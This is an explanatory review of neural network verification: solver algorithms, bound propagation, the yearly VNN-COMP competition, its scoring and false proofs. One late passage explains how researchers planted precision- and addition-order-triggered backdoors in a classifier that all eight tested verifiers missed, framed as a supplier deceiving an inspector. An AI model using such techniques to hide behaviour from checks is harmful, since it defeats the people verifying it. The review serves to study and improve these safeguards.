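These proofs had their own weakness because the program used rounded numbers instead of exact arithmetic, which would have been at least ten times slower. The program checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations when the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues had proved the algorithm sound, but they acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee that the program is sound.

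### Image networks

Huang and colleagues at Oxford had posted their work four months before Reluplex appeared. Their tool, DLV, checks a network's classification of a single image. The user chooses a region around the image in which a person would see the same object, and a set of small changes to apply to the image. DLV then searches the region for an image that the network classifies differently.

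Each pixel takes one of 256 values, so the region contains finitely many images. But if each pixel of a 28 by 28 image can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are about 10^374 possibilities. DLV therefore usually changes only some of the units in a hidden layer, chosen for their extreme values, and uses the Z3 solver to carry the analysis from layer to layer.

This allowed DLV to work on very large networks, including one with 138 million parameters. It took about 20 minutes to find an altered stop sign that a traffic-sign network classified as a speed limit of 30. It took a few seconds to alter a speed limit sign of 80 so that the network classified it as 30 with 99% confidence.

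If DLV finds no misclassification, the region may still contain one. DLV is certain to find any misclassification in the region only if its steps are so small that no other class can occur between the two ends of a step. Huang and colleagues concede that computing such steps is impractical. In one of their examples, DLV checked nine grid points around an input and found no change of class, although the region contained one. It found the change only when it took finer steps in the next layer.

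Katz and colleagues objected that DLV could miss irregularities between its grid points. Huang and colleagues doubted that Reluplex could handle practical networks, since their digit classifier alone had 630,016 ReLUs, about 2,100 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Both objections were valid. DLV was good for finding failures in large networks, but Reluplex was better for proving something about every input in a region, if the network was small enough.

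Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, also covered every input in a region, and added a cheap way to rule out cases. Suppose a ReLU's input c lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output d then satisfies three linear inequalities:

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

On a graph, these bounds form a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. In the two-unit network, the first output is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2, so their sum is at most 1. This is the exact answer, and finding it requires no splitting. In larger networks the triangles usually leave some slack, so a solver still has to split. Even so, tighter linear bounds became central to later tools.

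Ehlers's tool, Planet, uses a SAT solver, a program for logic problems with true-or-false variables, to choose which units are on. A linear programming solver checks whether each partial choice is possible. When it isn't, Planet looks for a small group of choices that already conflict and records it, so the search never tries that combination again. Planet also handles max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs. These units were common in image networks, and Reluplex did not support them.

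On 500 questions about a small network that predicts vehicle collisions, Yices and Gurobi alone were too slow to be practical. With Ehlers's inequalities added, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases, so the inequalities evidently mattered more than the rest of Planet.

Planet's results on handwritten digits show how narrow a proof about an image could be. The network had 1,341 nodes and about 2^210 combinations of unit states (Ehlers gives 2^162, but the factors in the paper multiply to the larger number). Ehlers took one image of a 3 and allowed every pixel except those near the border to change by up to 8%. Planet proved in under two minutes that no such change would make the network classify the image as a 4. With changes of up to 12%, it ran for four hours without an answer. The proof covered only one image and one wrong digit, so it did not rule out the network classifying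 an altered 3 as an 8. A single ACAS Xu proof covered every flight state within a range of distances, angles and speeds.

### A shared test case

Katz and colleagues put their program and experiments online, so other researchers could test new tools on the same questions. Bak and Tran (2022) write in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* that the analysis of ACAS Xu led to a significant body of formal methods research on neural networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original algorithm to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks in the field's yearly competition.

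Bak and Tran also point out that most of this research examined the networks alone, without the closed loop in which each advisory affects the next input. None of the ten properties covers a whole encounter.

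## How did the verification tools develop from one another?

Reluplex took hours to prove some properties of networks with 300 ReLUs. Over the next few years, researchers in logic, program analysis, hybrid systems and machine learning built faster verifiers. Most groups wrote their own code but borrowed one another's ideas, and by 2026 many of the tools worked in much the same way.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) made the early tools easier to compare by showing that Reluplex and Planet were both forms of branch and bound. Both split a problem into cases according to whether a ReLU is on or off, and discard a case if a simplified version of it has no solution. They differ in how they simplify. If a ReLU's input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, Reluplex only limits the output to at most u, whereas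 Planet uses Ehlers's sloping upper line. For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, Reluplex's limits allow y to reach 2, while Planet's give the true maximum of 1.

Bunel and colleagues improved both the bounds and the choice of splits, which made their solver almost 100 times faster than the earlier ones. In 2019 they extended the work in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, where splitting on ReLUs succeeded on image networks for which earlier methods had often failed. Halving the range of one input helps a lot when a network has five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, but hardly at all when it has thousands of pixels.

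### Logic solvers after Reluplex

Marabou started as a new implementation of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the DeepSoI procedure has replaced Reluplex as the default. Reluplex repaired one ReLU at a time, and each repair could break something else. DeepSoI adds up how far each ReLU is from its correct output and looks for values that bring this total to zero. When Marabou splits the problem into cases, it splits on the ReLU that affects this total most.

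Marabou can also produce a proof for a separate program to check, which guards against bugs and rounding errors in the solver. Suppose the claim is that y in the two-unit network cannot reach 1.5. Ehlers's inequalities add up to y ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. The proof records which inequalities to add and what to multiply each one by, and the checker repeats the sum. If Marabou had to split the problem into cases, the proof is a tree with one such record for each final case. In 2024, proof production worked with only some of Marabou's features, and not when several processors shared the search.

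NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is a separate program that follows the design of general logic solvers more closely. One part chooses which units are on, and another uses bounds to check whether that choice is possible. When a choice fails, NeuralSAT records the conflict as a rule, as Planet did. In the two-unit network, such a rule would be that the units cannot both have positive inputs. Marabou's developers were still working towards a full version of this technique in 2024. NeuralSAT's team reports in Ladner and colleagues that the tool needs no tuning for individual problems, unlike many other verifiers.

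### Running a network on a whole set

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, runs a program on a simple shape that contains every possible value, instead of on one value at a time. Interval arithmetic is a crude form of it that uses a box as the shape, and a box cannot represent the fact that two units depend on the same input.

In 2018 a group at ETH Zurich presented AI2, a verifier that could use zonotopes instead. A zonotope is a centre plus several terms, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1, and different units can share terms. In the two-unit network, ReLU(x) always lies between the parallel lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. With e₁ and e₂ standing for unknown numbers between −1 and 1, the two outputs become

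ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4
ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4

The x terms cancel when the outputs are added, leaving 1/2 + (e₁ + e₂)/4, which lies between 0 and 1. This is the exact range, and the calculation needed no splitting.

The same group's next method, DeepPoly, bounded each unit with one line above and one below, which no longer had to be parallel. The group's tool, ERAN, combined several such methods, and later versions could bound small sets of ReLUs together. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, takes the same general approach with several kinds of zonotope, though apparently without ERAN's code. When it runs on an ordinary processor, it also accounts for rounding, which Reluplex did not do rigorously. PyRAT splits the input ranges of small networks, while for large ones it splits ReLUs and uses graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of similar calculations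 at once.

Hybrid systems researchers had been computing sets of reachable states for years, and they applied the same methods to networks. Vanderbilt University's NNV uses star sets. Like a zonotope, a star set is a centre plus multiples of fixed directions, but in a star set any linear inequalities can limit the multipliers. NNV can therefore cut the set exactly where a ReLU switches. In the two-unit network, it can cut the input at x = 0.

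Each piece of the output remains linked to the inputs that produced it. If the specification required y to be at most 0.5, NNV could return every counterexample (all x above 0.5 or below −0.5), whereas most verifiers stop at the first one they find. But each cut can double the number of sets, so NNV first searches for counterexamples by simulation, then tries approximate sets, and uses exact sets only if necessary.

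Stony Brook University's nnenum also uses star sets, with several levels of approximation. A Python rewrite of NNV, called n2v, entered the yearly verification competition in 2026. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, relies on zonotopes. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes it as mainly using polynomial zonotopes, which can follow curved outlines. A year later, the CORA team competed with plain zonotopes, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Plain zonotopes fit less closely, but CORA split the problem into many pieces and processed them in batches on a GPU. NNV and CORA can also verify networks that steer physical systems.

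### Defences with a proof attached

Machine learning researchers turned to verification after others kept breaking their defences against adversarial examples. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, recall that many of the defences in one conference's papers had been broken before the review period ended. Wong and Kolter wanted a guarantee against every attack of a given size, including attacks not yet invented.

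They could also choose how to train the network, which an engineer checking a finished one cannot do. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained a network and its guarantee together. They used the network's steepest possible slope to bound how much its output could change. In the two-unit network, for example, y is 0 at x = 0 and its slope is never steeper than 1 in either direction, so y cannot exceed 1 within a distance of 1 from x = 0. Finding the steepest slope is hard when a network has many inputs and units, so they replaced the exact problem with a semidefinite program, an easier optimisation problem whose answer is never lower than the true one. They then added this answer to the quantity that training minimises.

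The resulting network had 500 hidden units and misclassified 4.2% of handwritten digits. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error rate above 35%. The strongest attacks they tried raised it to about 16%, so the true worst case lay between those two figures.

Wong and Kolter started from Ehlers's triangle. Solving a linear program for every training image would have taken far too long, so they used its dual, a second problem for which every valid solution gives a bound on the first. They showed that they could find a valid solution with one backward pass through the network, almost the same calculation used to adjust the weights during training. Their method also worked on deeper networks. For a convolutional network classifying the same kind of digits, they proved that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could not raise the error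 rate above 5.8%.

Neither method was much use on a network trained for the other. Raghunathan and colleagues compared them on two networks of the same size and shape:

| Network trained with | Error under attack | Semidefinite guarantee | Linear guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| the semidefinite bound | 15% | at most 35% | at most 99% |
| the linear bound | 22% | at most 93% | at most 26% |

Both networks withstood attacks fairly well, so a guarantee of "at most 99%" reflects a loose bound rather than a fragile network. Raghunathan and colleagues compare this kind of training to writing a program so that someone can verify it. That is sensible for a new system, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to check a network someone else has already trained. Later in 2018, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, by the same three researchers, described a tighter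 relaxation and gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it. Semidefinite programs remained slow, however, and the linear bounds spread instead.

### Tuning the lines

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which bounds each unit between two lines whose slopes can differ. In the two-unit network, Ehlers's upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, already give the exact maximum of 1. For the lower line there is a choice. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, since it is below the input when the input is positive and below zero when the input is negative. With slope a for the first unit and b for the second,

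y ≥ ax + b(−x) = (a − b)x

The lowest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is −|a − b|. This gives a bound of −1 when the slopes are 1 and 0, and a bound of 0, the true minimum, when the slopes are equal.

In a deeper network, CROWN begins at the output and works backwards. It replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, until the output's bound is a formula in the inputs alone. It then substitutes the input ranges. The x terms can cancel because CROWN keeps formulas until this last step, whereas interval arithmetic turns formulas into numbers at every layer. CROWN also works for smooth units such as the logistic function. It could bound a network with over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

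CROWN sets each lower slope to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Wong and Kolter had used u/(u − l) instead. Both rules give the two units equal slopes in the example, so both find the minimum of 0. If x instead lies between −1 and 0.9, CROWN's rule gives the first unit a slope of 0 and the second a slope of 1, so the bound falls to −0.9. Wong and Kolter's rule gives slopes of about 0.47 and 0.53, and a bound of about −0.05.

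The line that fits each unit best can therefore be a poor choice for the network as a whole. Even so, in their tests, Zhang and colleagues could prove robustness within distances up to 26% larger with CROWN's rule than with Fast-Lin, a method that uses the same slopes as Wong and Kolter.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) dropped the fixed rules and tuned the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing each one a little in whichever direction improves the bound. Starting from slopes of 1 and 0 in the example, gradient ascent lowers a and raises b until they meet. Wong and Kolter had already included these free slopes in their formulas, but fixed them in advance for simplicity.

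Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier remains sound even if it stops tuning early or tunes badly. Tuning can also give tighter bounds than linear programming. A linear program takes the limits on the inner units as given, while Xu and colleagues also tuned the lines used to compute those limits.

### Splitting without a linear program

Plain bound propagation still ignored the conditions that splitting introduced. Suppose a verifier splits on the first unit and considers the case where it is on, so that x ≥ 0 and the unit's output is x. Bound propagation still minimises x over the whole range from −1 to 1 and gets −1, although the output cannot be negative. The verifier could shorten the input range in this example, but a condition on a unit deep inside a network doesn't correspond to a simple range of inputs.

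*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the condition into the bound by subtracting βx, where β is any non-negative number. Since x isn't negative in this case, x − βx is never more than x, and its minimum is a valid lower bound. Over the whole range, the minimum of (1 − β)x is −|1 − β|. Setting β to 1 gives 0, the correct answer. In practice, gradient ascent tunes β along with the slopes.

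The same idea exposes contradictory splits. Suppose one split requires x ≥ 0.5 and another requires x ≤ 0.3. If some input satisfied both, then 0.5 − x and x − 0.3 would each be zero or negative, and a verifier could add any positive multiple of them to a lower bound without making it too high. But

β(0.5 − x) + β(x − 0.3) = 0.2β

and this grows without limit as β grows, so no such input exists. Plain bound propagation cannot detect such empty cases, and it may never finish a proof because of them. Xu and colleagues had called a linear programming solver for this check when they needed it. With β, bound propagation and branch and bound are complete on their own.

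Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 100 robustness questions about a small photograph classifier, with a limit of one hour each. An older branch-and-bound verifier based on linear programming averaged 2,368 seconds and 1,021 cases per question, and ran out of time on 36% of them. β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and 208,018 cases, and ran out of time on 3%, so it took about 4,000 times less time per case. The older verifier's figures came from its own developers, who used different machines, so the comparison reflects hardware as well as algorithms. But being able to use a GPU was part of β-CROWN's advantage, because a GPU can bound thousands of cases together, and linear programming solvers are hard to run that way.

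Splitting also improved bounds that were almost useless alone. On one digit-recognition network trained to resist attacks, bounds using fixed lines verified 1% of the test images. A semidefinite verifier reached 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN, which adds splitting, verified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds per image. Attacks succeeded on 23.5% of the images, so no verifier could have exceeded 76.5%.

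### Where the lines of descent met

DeepPoly came from program analysis and CROWN from machine learning, but their bounds are so similar that Wang and colleagues list them in a single column. Xu and colleagues group both with Wong and Kolter's method. Other groups soon adopted such bounds. Marabou now computes them by default each time it reaches a new case, and the nnenum team added similar ones to its star sets. Armando Tacchella, who had helped build the first proof tool in 2010, later worked on NeVer2, a verifier from 2024. NeVer2 uses bound propagation to decide which ReLUs to split and star sets to represent the results.

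Ideas also moved the other way. α,β-CROWN, the tool that grew out of this work, combines the tuned slopes α with the multipliers β. Its developers later added cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of unit states. The tool derives some of these inequalities from cases it has already proved, so they serve much the same purpose as the rules that NeuralSAT learns from failed choices. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can still pass the problem to Gurobi, a conventional optimisation program.

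In 2024, four of the eight teams in the yearly verification competition chose machines with GPUs. By 2026, ten of thirteen did. That count slightly overstates how much the teams agreed, since NNV used its GPU only for a statistical method with probabilistic guarantees.

In 2017 Bunel and colleagues credited optimisation with the bounds, formal verification with the logic solvers, and machine learning with relaxations that exploit a network's layers. That now gives machine learning too little credit, because its researchers also contributed the backward pass, tuning by gradients and the use of GPUs, which seem to account for most of the later gains in speed. Formal methods researchers had already worked out how to split a problem so that the search always reaches an answer, and what it means for that answer to be sound. Optimisation is easy to overlook because all of these tools use it. For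 example, the β in β-CROWN and the multipliers in Marabou's proofs are both dual variables, which set how much weight each inequality gets.

A history that covers only one community misses much of this development. For example, *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025) covers ten years of techniques from well-known formal verification conferences. Wong and Kolter's paper falls outside its scope because it appeared at a machine learning conference.

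Shared components can also spread faults. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou gave unsound answers on a set of vision networks. Marabou had computed DeepPoly-style bounds and passed the rest of the problem to Gurobi, which returned "no solution" in cases where the testers expected counterexamples. The proof checker could not have detected these errors because it checks only the results of Marabou's own solver.

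New developers can now start from techniques combined from earlier tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier from 2026, searches for a counterexample and then applies CROWN and tuned slopes from the α,β-CROWN team's public library. It does no splitting. Stony Brook researchers produced Vibecheck in two months with an AI writing the code. It combines zonotopes, star sets, tuned slopes and branch and bound on a GPU.

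## What does the yearly verification competition measure, and what has it shown?

Developers often tested their verifiers on problems, machines and time limits they chose themselves, which made published results hard to compare. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives every tool the same problems. According to the VNN-COMP website, the competition grew out of a 2019 workshop. The first call for entries went out in February 2020 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list. The seventh competition took place in July 2026 at the Symposium on AI Verification in Lisbon.

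### Ten points or minus 150

Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with a hundred images. The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines that cost the same. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one with fewer processors and a GPU.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If the network violates the property on that input, the reported proof was wrong. If no tool finds a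 valid counterexample, the reported proof counts as correct.

The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and they count negative totals as zero. A wrong answer therefore lowers a tool's score much more on a small benchmark. On cersyve, which has 12 instances, one wrong answer reduces a tool's score to zero. On safeNLP, which has 1,080, it lowers the score by at most 1.4 points out of 100.

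### A language for the questions

Since 2021 the competition has used two shared formats: ONNX for the networks and VNN-LIB for the properties. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the tool must either find one or show that none exists. For the fan network and its speed limit of 8, the main part of the file in version 2.0 would look like this:

```
(declare-network fan
  (declare-input X real [1])
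  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 8.0))
```

No input satisfies all three assertions, because the speed never exceeds 7, so the property holds.

Version 1.0 had only the assertions. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists its faults. It had no formal grammar, so tools accepted slightly different dialects. It could not specify whether numbers were exact or rounded, and it allowed only one network with one input and one output. Benchmark designers worked around such restrictions by altering the network. For example, LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, needed a limit on the output that depended on the input. Its designers had to add connections that copied the input into the output, so the tools verified a modified network.

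Cordeiro and colleagues had criticised the format in 2025. They knew it well, since the group included several of the competition's organisers, a PyRAT developer and Guy Katz of Reluplex. They argued that verification is a programming-language problem. Methods for training a network to have a property and methods for verifying it had developed into separate pipelines, and only the verifiers had a formal language for stating the property. Matthew Daggitt, one of the critics, helped to write version 2.0 of the format and announced its release on the mailing list in December 2025.

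Version 2.0 can refer to several networks, or to two copies of the same one, so a user can ask whether raising an input ever lowers the output, or whether a retrained network still agrees with the old one. Each number also has a type. The type "float32" means the question is about rounded arithmetic, while "real" lets the tool treat the network as an exact mathematical function, even though the answer may then be wrong for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues allowed this because many existing tools work that way, and they did not want to declare them all non-compliant.

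They checked their definitions in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, but ONNX still has no formal definition. The meaning of a query therefore depends on someone else defining exactly what the network file means. A working group has been writing a formal definition for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

In 2026, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track, the main part of the competition, came in both versions of the language. An extended track had six more, some of them in version 2.0 only. One extended-track benchmark tested the ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its instances.

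### The 2026 results

The table shows selected results from the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
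| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances. SuperSimple, which tries an attack and then bounds without splitting, solved 1,551. Nearly half the instances were therefore within reach of very simple methods.

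Vibecheck did very well for a tool built in two months. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. Vibecheck made no mistakes and finished far ahead of nnenum, an older tool from the same group. Most of the benchmarks had been public for years, so all the teams had plenty to test against. On a new benchmark of image classifiers that are hard to verify, Vibecheck solved 33 of 60 instances. Only α,β-CROWN solved more, with 38.

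The count of wrong answers includes both false proofs and faulty counterexamples. Agate, an unfinished tool that came last, had 955 wrong answers, many because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 86 wrong answers on safeNLP alone, which reduced its score there to zero. If it had given no answer in those cases, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

The 2025 competition was smaller. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and an eighth team withdrew. The 2026 competition had thirteen tools. The rules have also changed over the years. The first competition, in 2020, came before the shared formats, the penalty for a wrong answer went up after 2022, and the speed bonus ended in 2025. Because of these changes, and because every score is relative to that year's best tool, the totals cannot be used to measure progress from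 year to year. In the 2026 report, Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed for that purpose.

Results on ACAS Xu give a rough idea of the progress. In 2017, Reluplex left 5 of its 171 checks unsettled, and a single proof could take 50 hours. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45, which were all proofs. Some of the gain since 2017 comes from faster hardware.

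### What the tools proved

The networks in the regular track range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million in VGG-16, a well-known image classifier. The table gives some examples. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What a proof establishes | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | All points in a box of encoded sentences get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
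| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advisory meets a stated rule throughout a range of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| Collins RUL | 60,000–262,000 | The estimated remaining life of an aircraft part stays within limits or changes in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | One small photograph keeps its label if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | One small photograph keeps its label under small changes | 160 of 200 |
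| VGG-16 | 138 million | One photograph keeps its label when certain pixels change | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16 but only 123 of 200 for vision transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

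Making image classifiers robust also reduces their accuracy. One robust network in the new benchmark sorts ordinary photographs into ten categories with 57% accuracy. For 35% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same if each pixel value changed by up to 8/255.

The networks in the safeNLP benchmark are two small classifiers, not language models. Each takes an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that encodes a sentence, passes it through 128 ReLUs and chooses between two classes. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, produces the embeddings. One classifier deals with people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other with medical queries.

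For each sentence in the positive class, the designers made variants by altering characters and words and by having another language model, Vicuna, reword it. They encoded all the variants and took the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them. The specification requires the classifier to label every point in the box positive. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples for the other 662.

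A proof guarantees the right label for every variant the designers generated, but they could have checked that by running the classifier on each one. The proof also covers any other sentence whose embedding falls in the box. This wider guarantee is hard to interpret because an ordinary paraphrase may fall outside the box, and much of the box may correspond to no sentence at all, so a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen the inputs of larger systems, which seems reasonable as long as nobody assumes the guarantee covers the larger system.

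### False proofs

A false proof can go unnoticed when no tool can find a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team removed from the ViT benchmark nearly all instances where an attack could find a counterexample. Marabou's unsound answers on vision networks came from this benchmark, where in 2023 it reported every instance as proved.

In 2026 a tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, also reported that it had proved all 200 instances in the ViT benchmark. It scored full marks because no other tool found a counterexample. The results may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and ViT's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

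In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on properties they knew to be false. They chose random inputs and picked a point near the edge of the permitted region around each one. They then trained a network to misclassify that point by a tiny margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. The planted points were very close to the boundary between the two classes, at an average distance of 0.00026 in one network whose inputs could change by 0.5. Strong attacks with 1,000 restarts missed 206 of the planted points across 26 networks, and those 206 became the test.

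On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs of all nine false properties. The two tools share a library for computing bounds, which was written as if a pooling layer always moves its window by the window's width. When a layer moved its window by a different amount, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou also gave false proofs, and nobody has established the exact cause.

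The α,β-CROWN team submitted a version of this test to the 2026 competition. Their own tool gave one wrong answer and lost first place on the benchmark to Vibecheck. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof that verification is NP-complete. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check, which would expose wrong answers even when nobody knows the right one.

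### Rounding and the network in use

Until 2026 the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small amount, to allow for rounding. This could make a true property look false. Suppose the fan's speed must be at most 7, which is exactly the maximum it reaches on permitted inputs. An input of 2.0001 lies just outside the permitted range and gives a speed of 7.0003, so with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, it would count as a counterexample.

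Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must meet its limits exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of the ONNX software to check the output. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample cannot count against a tool that claimed a proof. In the fan example, one tool could report the input 2 as a counterexample, another could prove the property, and both would score. The organisers accept this as a compromise and note that borderline cases may still depend on the software that runs the network.

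*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how much a network's answers can depend on floating-point precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 instead of the 1 that 64-bit arithmetic gives. The output of a unit that computes this sum therefore shows which precision the network is running in. Szász and colleagues put such a unit into a digit classifier and used it to trigger a backdoor that changed the answers. The network was 98.11% accurate in one precision and 0.11% accurate in the other.

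The order of additions matters as well. In 64-bit arithmetic,

1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53 = 2, but 2^53 + 1 + 1 − 2^53 = 0

because each 1 disappears when added to 2^53 separately. A verifier using interval arithmetic in the first order obtains a range containing only 2. That is correct for the mathematical network and wrong for a machine that adds in the second order. Machines do differ in this way. With one of the backdoored networks, accuracy on the same GPU and software was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten.

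Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly. All eight missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors, although that order backdoor was never triggered in any of the environments they tried. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain a weight of 2^53 by accident, so the experiment mostly concerns a supplier who wants to deceive an inspector. Szász and colleagues offer no solution, but say that bounds could be sound if the verifier followed the exact order of operations, precision and rounding of a fixed machine. That may suit aircraft makers, who can keep their hardware and software unchanged, better than companies running networks on rented GPUs.

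Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference between the verified network and the running one the implementation gap. One way to close it is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 test problems for tools that check ordinary software. The problems are written in plain C, with networks of up to about 170,000 parameters.

VNN-COMP gives no extra credit to tools that handle rounding soundly. PyRAT does so only when it runs on a CPU. It competed on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and chose one with a GPU in 2026.

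### Who sets the questions

Anyone may propose a benchmark, but at least 13 of the 24 in the regular track came from teams that also had a tool in the 2026 competition. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the competitors vote for it.

Teams might propose benchmarks that suit their own tools, but the 2026 scores give only mixed support for this concern. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all 17 benchmarks proposed by others and lost points only on its own team's. But on LSNC-ReLU, another of that team's benchmarks, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove anything, so every other tool lost about 90 points or more.

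A subtler problem is that designers simplify their benchmarks until the tools can handle them. The ViT designers used few layers and replaced one standard operation with an easier one, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. For a benchmark based on YOLO, a system that finds objects in pictures, the designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. Another benchmark uses a single large network in place of a tree of small ones. These changes are understandable, since the organisers learn little from an instance that no tool can solve. But a high score then applies to the simplified network, and nobody has shown how much of it would carry over to the original.

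The scores also cannot distinguish a proof from a good guess. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still earned credit for 204 proofs and scored 100 on two benchmarks, whose networks have only two or four inputs.

LSNC-ReLU and cersyve come closest to the control problems that engineers care about, because they combine a controller with a model of the machine it controls. LSNC-ReLU replaces the equations of a small drone with another ReLU network, so that the tools only have to handle ReLUs. Networks that control a machine over many steps have a separate competition, which Sasaki's *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* describes as complementary to VNN-COMP.

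## How is a neural network verified when it steers a physical system?

A proof about a network alone usually covers one output at a time. That is not enough when each output affects the next input, as with the thermostat.

Bak and Tran examined whole encounters instead of single advisories. They worked backwards from unsafe states and found the ACAS Xu prototype unsafe. In one failing encounter, the networks advised a weak right turn for nine seconds while the distance to the intruder fell from 4,208 to 2,532 feet. They advised a strong right turn only at 2,306 feet, seven seconds before the aircraft lost vertical separation.

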